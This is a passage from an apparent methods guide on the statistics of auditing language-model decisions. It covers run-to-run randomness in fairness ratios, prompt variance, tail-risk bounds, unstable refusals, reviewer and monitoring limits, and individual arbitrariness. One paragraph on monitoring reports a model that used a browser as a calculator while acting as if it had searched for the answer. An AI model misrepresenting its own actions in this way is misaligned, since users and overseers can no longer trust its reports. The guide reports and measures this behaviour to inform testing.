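When the same 2,000 people are screened again, only the screener's randomness can change the result. If the floor is 0.10 in each group, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is half that, 0.05, so the number shortlisted from each group of 1,000 has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. If the ratio averages 0.83 over many runs, 95 per cent of individual runs will fall between 0.78 and 0.90. About 13 per cent will fall below 0.80, so the firm could pass the four-fifths test on one run and fail it on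 the next with the same applicants and settings.

If the firm has run its screener only once, it does not know that the average is 0.83, because chance affected that run's result. A second run would then usually fall between 0.75 and 0.92. Results vary much more between runs when applicant pools are small. With 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, about a third of runs would fall below 0.80.

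The ordinary interval already includes this randomness, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance, so the assessor should not add it again. Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval only from 0.72–0.96 to 0.74–0.94, because most of the uncertainty comes from which people happened to apply.

The firm may also be tempted to rerun its screener and report only the most favourable ratio, which would typically be about 0.88 with ten runs. It should decide on the number of runs beforehand and report the average.

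A significance test can disagree with the four-fifths rule. If both groups had the same underlying selection rate, a gap of 5 points or more would occur in only about 1.2 per cent of samples this large, so the firm's gap is statistically significant although its ratio is above 0.80. With 100 applicants per group, the same gap would be far from significant. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, found that significance tests are of limited value in small samples for this reason. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) argues that the rule and the test both have drawbacks, whether used alone or together. Reporting the ratio with its interval avoids choosing between two yes-or-no answers.

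Comparing more than two groups adds another problem. The adverse-impact ratio uses the highest selection rate as its reference, and with several groups the highest rate is partly due to luck. Suppose five groups of 100 applicants all have the same 30 per cent chance of selection. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 35 per cent and the lowest about 25, a ratio of roughly 0.70 even though the groups' chances are identical. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI systems that take actions, compares the range of scores across six groups with a noise floor that is also a range across six, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores is normally wider than the gap between two scores picked in advance.

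### Variation that more applicants cannot remove

So far the firm has kept its prompt fixed. Suppose the log ratios from other prompts the hiring manager would accept are scattered around the current prompt's with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a typical rewording moves the ratio by about 8 per cent. Adding this variance (0.0064) to the ordinary variance (0.0053) gives 0.0117. The 95 per cent interval for a prompt the firm has not tested then runs from 0.67 to 1.03, which includes both a serious disparity and no disparity.

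| What the range describes | Variation included | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns on the same applicants, if the average is 0.83 | Chance in each decision | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Applicants in general, current prompt | Chance and who applies | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Applicants in general, untested prompt | Chance, who applies and the wording | 0.67 to 1.03 |

With an unlimited number of applicants, the last range would still run from 0.71 to 0.97. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula. In a simplified form, when an assessor runs *N* cases *R* times under each of *V* prompts, the variance of the average result is

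*B*/*N* + *P*/*V* + *C*/(*NV*) + *W*/(*NVR*).

*B* is the variance between cases and *W* is the average variance between runs, as in the earlier formula for repeated runs. *P* is how much the prompts differ overall, and *C* is how much their effect varies from case to case. Testing more cases reduces the contribution of every component except *P*, which the assessor can reduce only by testing more prompts.

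A large sample can therefore give false confidence. The firm's ordinary 95 per cent interval would contain the true ratio for an untested prompt only about 81 per cent of the time. With ten times as many applicants, the interval would be much narrower and would contain the true ratio only about 41 per cent of the time. Messing found the same pattern in simulations and in a large set of human votes on chatbot replies.

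The firm can estimate the effect of wording by running the same 2,000 applicants through several prompts. Using the same people removes the uncertainty about who applied, but results still vary by chance from run to run. Two prompts that treat everyone identically could easily give 0.83 and 0.79 in single runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking one reply per prompt confuses the effect of the prompt with ordinary variation between replies. The firm should run each prompt more than once and subtract the variance between runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, describes statistical models that separate these sources of variance.

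The 0.08 figure is invented, and the real one could be much smaller. In Messing's analysis of 141 replies from a safety test, the choice of judging model accounted for 44 per cent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent. Vohra and Ravikiran's two paraphrases hardly changed the difference between names once they had matched the applications. But a ratio from real applicants also reflects differences in work history, and a prompt could change how much weight the screener gives those differences even if it ignores names. A small pilot with the firm's own applicants would be better evidence than either study.

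The firm needs the wider interval if it wants its finding to hold after the prompt is edited, or if it chose which prompt to test after seeing the results. It does not need the wider interval to assess the deployed prompt alone. Messing cites research in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of statistically significant findings.

### When randomness makes a ratio look better

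Random decisions move the ratio between the groups' shortlisting rates towards 1, even though they favour neither group. Suppose a perfectly stable screener would shortlist 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.67. If chance reverses a quarter of the decisions in each group, then out of every 100 people in group A, 45 of the original 60 stay on the shortlist and 10 of the 40 rejected applicants join them, which makes 55. In group B, 30 stay and 15 join, which makes 45. The ratio is now 45/55, or 0.82. If chance reversed half of all decisions, every applicant would have a 50 per cent chance of being shortlisted and the ratio would be 1.

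The figure of 0.82 correctly describes the outcomes if the deployed screener makes these random decisions, because applicants actually receive them. It is a measurement error if only the test is random, for example because the assessor used the default temperature while the firm runs its screener at zero. In that case, the test understates the disparity that applicants experience.

Even a real reduction of this kind is a poor defence of the screener. Its underlying bias towards group A has not changed, and a quarter of the people in each group now get the opposite of the decision they would otherwise have received. The firm would also find it harder to argue that the screener measures what the job requires.

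Making the system more stable can remove the improvement. If the firm's floor of 0.10 came from chance reversing about 5 per cent of all decisions, with everyone equally likely to be affected, the same screener without the randomness would have a ratio of 0.798, just below the warning level. If instead a fifth of each group had an even chance of passing and everyone else always got the same decision, 200 people in group A and 150 in group B would pass every time, a ratio of 0.75. The outcome for the fifth with even chances would then depend on how the firm settled their cases.

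Taking a majority vote over several runs can also widen or narrow the gap between groups, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note. If everyone in group A had a 60 per cent chance of being shortlisted on each run and everyone in group B had a 40 per cent chance, a vote over five runs would shortlist 68 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's would fall from 0.67 to 0.47. With chances of 10 and 5 per cent, the vote would shrink the gap from 5 percentage points to less than one, but the ratio would fall from 0.50 to 0.14.

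An assessor should therefore test at the settings applicants will face and report that ratio first. Before making any change to stabilise its screener, the firm should also calculate the ratio that would result.

### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews (2026) took most of these precautions in a November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and the researchers tested whether language models show the same disparity. They first gave four openly available models six emergency cases. They then tested 24 configurations of 17 models on those six cases and, for most configurations, on 50 more cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man or woman of one of four races. The prompt either stated the patient's race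 and sex or implied them through a name.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61 to 100 per cent of their replies. Copying would have made the models look unbiased even if they were not, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

They compared every patient with a White man who had the same case and, where the service allowed it, the same random seed. Sharing a seed makes the random choices in two replies more likely to match, which reduces noise in the comparison. For Ministral 3 14B, answers changed with identity about a third as often with shared seeds as with different ones. Sharing a seed made almost no difference for the configurations that reasoned at length.

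Pairing responses by seed can make a flip rate look misleadingly low. When the prompt stated the identity, changing it altered Ministral's decision on strong opioids in 7.6 per cent of pairs with a shared seed, while identical prompts with different seeds disagreed 17.1 per cent of the time. Someone comparing those two numbers might conclude that changing the identity made decisions more stable. When the seeds also differed, changing the identity altered the decision in 18.8 per cent of pairs, slightly more than the rate for identical prompts. Across the main panel, changing the identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt.

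The researchers made 1,386 comparisons in the larger study, and none was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Six differences were significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration. All six favoured Black patients, who received slightly higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids than the White man.

These results are stronger for pain ratings than for offers of opioids. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For offers of opioids, 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, a margin wide enough to include disparities that many patients would consider serious. The first study had only six cases, and Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations.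 With six cases, the smallest possible *p*-value was 0.031, which could not be significant after correction for the seven comparisons in each configuration. More runs would not have changed this, because the case was the unit of analysis.

Some of the null results provide little evidence about bias. For each of the six cases, Llama 3.2 always gave the same pain rating, whoever the patient was. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the larger set offered opioids to the White man at least 95 per cent of the time, so they could not have offered them much more often to anyone else.

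Using two names for each identity also prevented a probable false finding. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Patients in the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on average, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, but an audit that used only Greg Baker could have mistaken a reaction to one name for a reaction to race.

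Differences between configurations were far larger than any of these. Across the 17 configurations, the share of replies recommending the higher opioid dose for the White man ranged from 6 to 93 per cent. The 6 per cent came from a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B run on the researchers' own machine. A less compressed copy of the same model, reached through a provider, recommended the higher dose in 31 per cent of replies. The provider, serving software and prompt format also differed, so the compression may not be the cause. A hospital that switched between the two copies would still see the change in its patients' prescriptions, and neither audit would have shown a bias that could explain it.

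The audit is also limited because Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results and used only one wording and one temperature. Their intervals account for variation among similar patients but not for the effect of wording the question differently, as a hospital might.

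## Estimating the risk of rare harmful decisions

Young and Matthews averaged over many replies, so a few dangerous recommendations would hardly have changed their results. A risk assessment estimates how often a system makes serious errors like these and how much harm they do.

Suppose a firm screens résumés with a language model and counts it as a serious error when the model rejects someone who meets every listed requirement. The firm runs one such applicant's résumé once, and the applicant passes. If the real chance of rejection is 2 per cent, a single run will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time, and 50 runs will still miss it about 36 per cent of the time.

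Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single run can miss. They sent each of 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests in the single run, but to 74.0 per cent at least once in 10,000 runs. For Olmo 3 7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. Another model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63 per cent of requests. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the single run clearly missed many failures.

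### What a clean test proves

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a test with no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) | Failures still possible in 100,000 decisions |
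|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 10 |

A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the first bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to defend safety tests against the charge that they are worthless. A few hundred clean runs are good evidence against a harm that would occur once in 100 runs, but poor evidence against one that would occur once in 1,000. A system with the lower failure rate would complete 520 prompts without a failure 59 per cent of the time.

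The bound also applies only to the kind of case the assessor tested. If the firm tests neatly formatted résumés and real applicants send scans, 300 runs without a failure put no limit on the failure rate for scans. Calculating a bound also requires the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer's reported failure rate of 0 per cent, given without the number of runs, does not establish that there were no failures, because the figure may have been rounded.

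Very large tests are practical where software can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used evaluations of a million school mathematics problems, and where a model made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate was about 5 in a million. Shortlisting decisions have no comparably easy check. Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then count each harmful answer for less the more the alteration raised its probability. An answer that became 100 times more likely counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 runs, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the invented firm could not use it on a model hosted by a provider.

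### Why repeats cannot replace varied cases

The firm might reach 300 runs by submitting 30 résumés ten times each. These runs are not independent, because a résumé that passes once is likely to pass again. The within-case correlation measures how similar the results for the same résumé are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than results for different résumés, and 1 if each résumé always gets the same result.

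The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 10 runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

To see why, suppose a few résumés fail half the time and the rest never fail, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. A résumé that fails half the time would almost certainly fail at least once in ten runs, so the firm can be confident that none of its 30 résumés is of this kind. But about 10 per cent of all résumés could still be. Since those fail half the time, about 5 per cent of all decisions could be serious errors.

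Kaur warns that putting this effective sample size into the rule of three is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure probability varies smoothly from case to case. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 3.4 per cent. The firm cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it would have to take it from earlier tests or assume it. Counting only the 30 résumés is the cautious choice, and gives a bound of about 10 per cent that holds whatever the correlation is. With the same number of requests, the firm could run 300 different résumés, drawn at random, once each, for a bound of 1 per cent. A single run gives little information about any one of those applicants, but together the runs limit the average failure rate.

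Published intervals sometimes use the number of runs as the sample size when they should use the number of cases. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that models correctly identified emergencies 100 per cent of the time, with an interval from 98.2 to 100 per cent. The test contained only two emergencies, but an interval that narrow requires about 200 answers. If the sample size is two, the 95 per cent upper bound on the proportion of other emergencies the models would miss is 78 per cent.

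Serious errors also tend to cluster on particular questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), giving models clean evidence reduced the average rate of high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent. But several questions had rates above 60 per cent when averaged across six ways of running the models. A test set that left out those questions would make the models look much safer, however often researchers repeated the test.

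Rewording a request can change the risk of a harmful answer as much as switching to a different request. When Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent under the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling cannot confirm the lowest estimates, but the researchers confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer runs.

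### Refusals that change between runs

Most experiments on unstable safety decisions use requests that a model ought to refuse. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judging model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, the label changed for 18 to 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage that changed within five runs at a single temperature.

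| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 |

Some of these changes were between refusing and answering with warnings. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average across models for all 20 runs fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and it is debatable whether answering them does harm. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, though there were only 15 of them.

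Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, because for Llama the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 about 95 per cent of the time. Matching the majority label is a sensible target for describing a model's usual behaviour but a poor one for assessing rare harm. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 19 of 20 runs, its majority label is "refuse", which leaves out the one answer that could hurt someone.

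The judge also adds noise. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies in all five runs at temperature zero, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of the requests (5.8 per cent). If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, this could account for more than half of Qwen's apparent changes at temperature zero. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such requests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judging models needed 11 runs on average before a majority vote reliably matched the verdict from 50 runs. An assessor can correct for the judge's noise by subtracting its baseline instability, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does.

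Missed failures also loosen the bound given by the rule of three. If a judge recognises only 80 per cent of serious errors, 300 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 240 runs checked by a perfect judge, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial systems. The study asked each of five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface that businesses use. Clinicians had rated six of the questions as very high risk. Across the five chatbots and two routes, those six questions gave 60 combinations. In 13 of them, the chatbot answered directly in some runs and not in others. In five of the 13, it answered directly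 at most six times in 100, so a single run would usually have missed the behaviour. The route mattered even more. Claude answered one question directly in every run through the programming interface and in none through the app, so a firm building on the interface could not rely on a test of the app.

### Rating severity from all the outputs

A risk assessment usually rates the severity of each kind of error. If the system is unstable, the assessor should also estimate how often each level of severity occurs, because rating one typical output can miss rare harmful ones. Suppose a triage system tells a patient with chest pain to seek care the same day in 98 runs out of 100, and to wait a week in the other two. The typical output is harmless, but among 10,000 similar patients about 200 would be told to wait. For severity levels that never appeared in the test, the assessor should estimate an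 upper bound on how often they occur.

*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* partly addresses the risk of rare harmful decisions. It ran 23 models three times on every referral and distinguished between unanimous and majority answers. It also separated errors that rated a case too urgent from errors that rated it not urgent enough, because a delay can harm the patient. But it counted a case as correct if two of the three runs were right, even if the third would have caused a dangerous delay.

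An overall error rate can hide where the worst errors are. In *GlobalDentBench* (2026), nearly a third of 19,080 answers to dental cases were potentially harmful, and a smaller group could have caused irreversible or life-threatening harm. Severe errors were most common in questions about general health, medicines and safety, at 14 per cent on average and 29 per cent for one model. Those figures are more useful than the overall rate to a dental practice that uses a model for advice on medicines.

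The definition of failure can also change a comparison between systems. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 risky prompts 100 times each at temperature zero. Gemma 3N produced 5,361 harmful replies per 100,000, about four times GPT-OSS 20B's rate of 1,262. When Broadwater also counted replies that should have been refusals, Gemma's rate was 11 times GPT-OSS's. Counting gibberish as well reduced the ratio to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced much more of it. The prompts were chosen for their risk, so applying these rates to a firm's ordinary traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of incidents.

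Stable decisions can still cause severe harm. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that near-deterministic settings made a model's advice more repeatable, but the model still told people with urgent symptoms to take less urgent action than they needed. Running each case once would have revealed this problem, provided the test included urgent cases.

### What a human reviewer changes

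A reviewer can stop an error before it does harm, so the rate of harm is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. This calculation applies only to decisions the reviewer sees. If a firm's recruiters read only the shortlisted résumés, they may remove unsuitable candidates, but they will not find qualified applicants the screener rejected.

The firm can measure the reviewer's miss rate by planting known errors among ordinary decisions. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10 per cent of errors. If the screener gets at most 1 per cent of decisions wrong, up to 0.1 per cent of all decisions, or 100 in 100,000, could be wrong and missed by the reviewer. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90 per cent rather than 95. The calculation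 also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and that the reviewer stays equally alert when real errors are rare. A reviewer who sees only one plausible output cannot tell that the next run would have contradicted it.

Some organisations review only a sample of decisions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical recommendations, warns that such reviews cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures. If 100,000 decisions contain ten severe errors and a reviewer checks a random 2 per cent, the reviewer has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the errors.

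### What monitoring can add

Defenders of lighter testing can argue that monitoring will reveal what a test missed. Monitoring does cover far more decisions than any test, and they are the decisions the model makes in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows why real cases matter. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

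Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate that OpenAI later observed. The least accurate was for how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and only measurement after release showed that the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers also estimated which failures their monitoring could miss. With about 700,000 sampled replies, they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that their audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. The monitoring could miss rarer failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The sample also excluded business traffic through the programming interface, so it could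 not reveal failures in a system like the invented firm's.

OpenAI could look for failures by checking the replies directly. Many organisations wait for complaints, but a rejected applicant rarely learns enough to make one. Suppose one in 20 wrongly rejected applicants complains. If 100,000 decisions bring no complaints, that is only as much evidence as 5,000 checked decisions with no serious errors, and up to 60 serious errors could have occurred. An organisation that doesn't know how many people complain can't use the lack of complaints to put an upper limit on the number of errors.

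Even a clear change in quality can be hard to explain. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored batches of real conversations from an interviewing system. The largest shift in scores came seven weeks after the last recorded release. Nobody could tell from the records whether the release had taken time to have its full effect, someone had made an unrecorded change, or different people were being interviewed.

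Instead of relying on complaints, the hypothetical firm can regularly have a recruiter read the résumés of a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the screener's decision. If 300 reviews find nobody who met every requirement, the firm can conclude that at most about 1 per cent of its rejections were serious errors of a kind the recruiter would recognise. If a review finds such an applicant, the firm may still have time to interview them, but a similar review of a triage system may come too late to help a patient who was wrongly sent home.

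## Arbitrary treatment of individuals as a finding of its own

A recruiter who rereads rejected résumés can recognise a serious error when an applicant met every listed requirement. But many applicants meet only most of the requirements, and a reasonable recruiter could decide either way. If the screener shortlists such an applicant on one run and rejects them on the next, their result depends on chance, even though neither decision is clearly wrong and the adverse-impact ratio may not change.

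An assessment needs to report group differences and individual instability separately, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. The perfectly stable screener described earlier has a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 between groups. A screener that gives every applicant a 30 per cent chance, regardless of their résumé, has a ratio of about 1 but gives different decisions in 42 per cent of repeated pairs.

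### Thirty-six versions of one complaint

Priest measured both on the same decisions, using complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Each model then chose remedies for its own rewrites, and a third system, Jev, gave probabilities for each remedy on both sets of rewrites.

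After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. Complaints written in the style of an older, college-educated or better-off person received slightly more generous remedies, and nine of the 12 registered comparisons supported this. Whether the style was urban, suburban or rural made no detectable difference.

Groups differed little in how often they received money. The largest gap was GPT-4o-mini's 0.47 percentage points between college and high-school styles, a ratio of 0.95. Pooling the new complaints with the exploratory ones raised one gap to 0.84 points, with an interval that reached 1.11.

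Individual complaints fared worse. The table shows how often two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, received different decisions about money. Jev's cutoff was set so that Jev awarded money as often as the model in the row above.

| System | Versions awarded money (per cent) | Pairs of versions that disagree (per cent) | Awards that another style would lose (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
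| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 3.8 | 22 |
| Jev, same texts | 8.6 | 3.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 6.3 | 28 |
| Jev, same texts | 11.4 | 2.6 | 11 |

The last column follows from the other two. For GPT-4o-mini, the two versions disagree in 3.8 per cent of pairs, and in half of those the first version wins money and the second does not. That is 1.9 per cent of all pairs, or 22 per cent of the 8.6 per cent in which the first version wins. The disagreement rate looks small mainly because awards are rare. Someone who won a refund would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of losing it if they had written in another of the 36 styles.

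Priest added the comparisons of monetary decisions after seeing the registered results, so they describe these complaints and do not confirm a prediction. The styles are a language model's imitation of how groups write, and the writing of real complainants may differ more or less than these styles do.

### Checking that the facts stayed the same

To check that the systems reacted to changes that should matter, Priest had GPT-4o-mini write a stronger and a weaker version of 200 complaints. The stronger version added a documented bank error with a financial loss, and the weaker one made the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference between the two versions was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the stronger version. The systems responded to the merits, although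 the edits sometimes changed more than the facts.

The rewrites could also have changed facts by accident. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals without seeing the decisions. Both caught at least 98 per cent of the deliberate edits. But Claude flagged a material change in 3.3 per cent of the style rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7 per cent, and they agreed on which ones only slightly more often than expected by chance.

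Removing every flagged rewrite lowered GPT-4o-mini's instability on those complaints only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent. The estimate for Jev also fell only slightly, but the interval included reductions of up to 45 per cent. Accidental changes of fact therefore explain little of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement but could explain more of Jev's.

Some of the disagreement would have occurred without rewriting. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini days later, 2.8 per cent received a different remedy. That figure counts changes between all three remedies, so the decision about money changed for at most 2.8 per cent of identical texts, compared with 3.8 per cent when the style changed.

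Priest also broke down by source the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money across versions of the same complaint. Style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6 per cent. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47 per cent, the particular rewrite for 39 per cent, and option order and chance together for 12 per cent. The 39 per cent may include some style effects that differed between the two rewriting models.

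The disagreement rates in the table only compare versions by the same rewriter, so they leave out the largest of these components. People who ask different chatbots to polish their complaints may therefore face more variation than the table suggests. Reducing the group gaps would not fix this. When Priest put all complaints into one standard style, GPT-4o-mini's education gap nearly disappeared, but individual decisions did not become detectably more stable.

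### Instability concentrated in a few cases

An average can also hide instability that severely affects a few people. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés, with each résumé shown under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. Average length and tone were almost the same for every group, and the factual sentences stayed largely accurate.

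The fourth sentence occasionally changed a lot. Llama 3.1 8B described one candidate for chief executive as able to "direct staff" and "collaborate with the board" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name. When the same résumé had a Black man's name, the model wrote about "staff management" and "fiscal accountability". A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

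To see whether such differences matter, the researchers had two models score applicants from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumés directly, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, as written by Gemma, the group differences disappeared or became negligible. An audit of group averages would have shown an improvement, even though individual decisions had become more sensitive to the applicant's name. With a passing score of 6, changing the name reversed 8.8 per cent of paired decisions by GPT-4o-mini, up from 5.6 per cent when it read the résumés directly, and 10.2 per cent of those by Gemma, up from 2.9 per cent.

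Few recruiters would read only one sentence, and both judges reversed 4.4 per cent of decisions when given the whole summary. Large differences in score remained a problem, though, among the tenth of applicants whose fourth sentences varied most in how far they presented the person as taking charge. Of these applicants, 15.2 per cent received scores at least two points apart when judged on the whole summary, compared with 7.2 per cent when judged on the résumé itself.

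Names were not the main source of the fragility. Nghiem and colleagues counted a shift as large if it exceeded 95 per cent of the differences between two runs under the same name. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where changing the name caused a large shift, changing only the random seed also did. The figure would have been about 20 per cent if the two were unrelated. An assessor could therefore find most of the fragile cases by running each résumé twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

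### Equally good models that disagree

Researchers met this problem before language models, in systems that learn to predict an outcome from past records. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity and proposes two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the organisation switched to a single competing model.

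They tested ambiguity and discrepancy on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Among simple models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy 17 per cent. Choosing by the smallest difference in accuracy between racial groups did not single out one model, because 102 models came within one percentage point of the best on that criterion too.

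Accuracy limits how often such models can disagree. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so models with error rates of 33 and 34 per cent can disagree about at most 67 per cent of people. Actual disagreement may be far lower. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a prediction tool in use for over 15 years and found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

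For a firm that uses a language model, the competitors are the prompts, settings and model versions it could equally well have chosen. Ambiguity, like the share of cases in which decisions ever disagree, cannot fall as the firm tests more competitors.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, connected multiplicity to the measurement of fairness. They retrained a model on many random samples of the same data and calculated its self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. Self-consistency is one minus the instability floor, with retrained models in place of repeated runs. With 101 models trained on the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, the rate at which two coin tosses agree. The differences in error rates between racial groups were nevertheless small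 on average.

Individual models often showed much larger differences between groups, but these mostly disappeared when Cooper and colleagues combined many models and excluded cases on which the models disagreed. They concluded that many published findings of unfairness reflect chance variation in a single training run, which is a strong reason not to judge a method from one model. An organisation that deploys a model with a large gap is still responsible for it, because the people it assesses are subject to that model's gap rather than the average.

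*Bias and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts a language model's bias and instability on one scale. It measures how strongly a model expects a man or a woman in sentences about different occupations. If the model gives "male" a probability of *p* and "female" the rest, its discrimination risk in that sentence is |2*p* − 1|. The total risk is the average of this over many sentences. Bias risk is the same formula applied to the average *p*, and volatility risk is the total risk minus the bias risk.

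Suppose a model gives "male" a probability of 0.9 in half the sentences about nurses and 0.1 in the other half. Its total risk is 0.8. The average probability is 0.5, so bias risk is zero and volatility accounts for all of it. A model that always gives 0.9 has the same total risk, all of it from bias.

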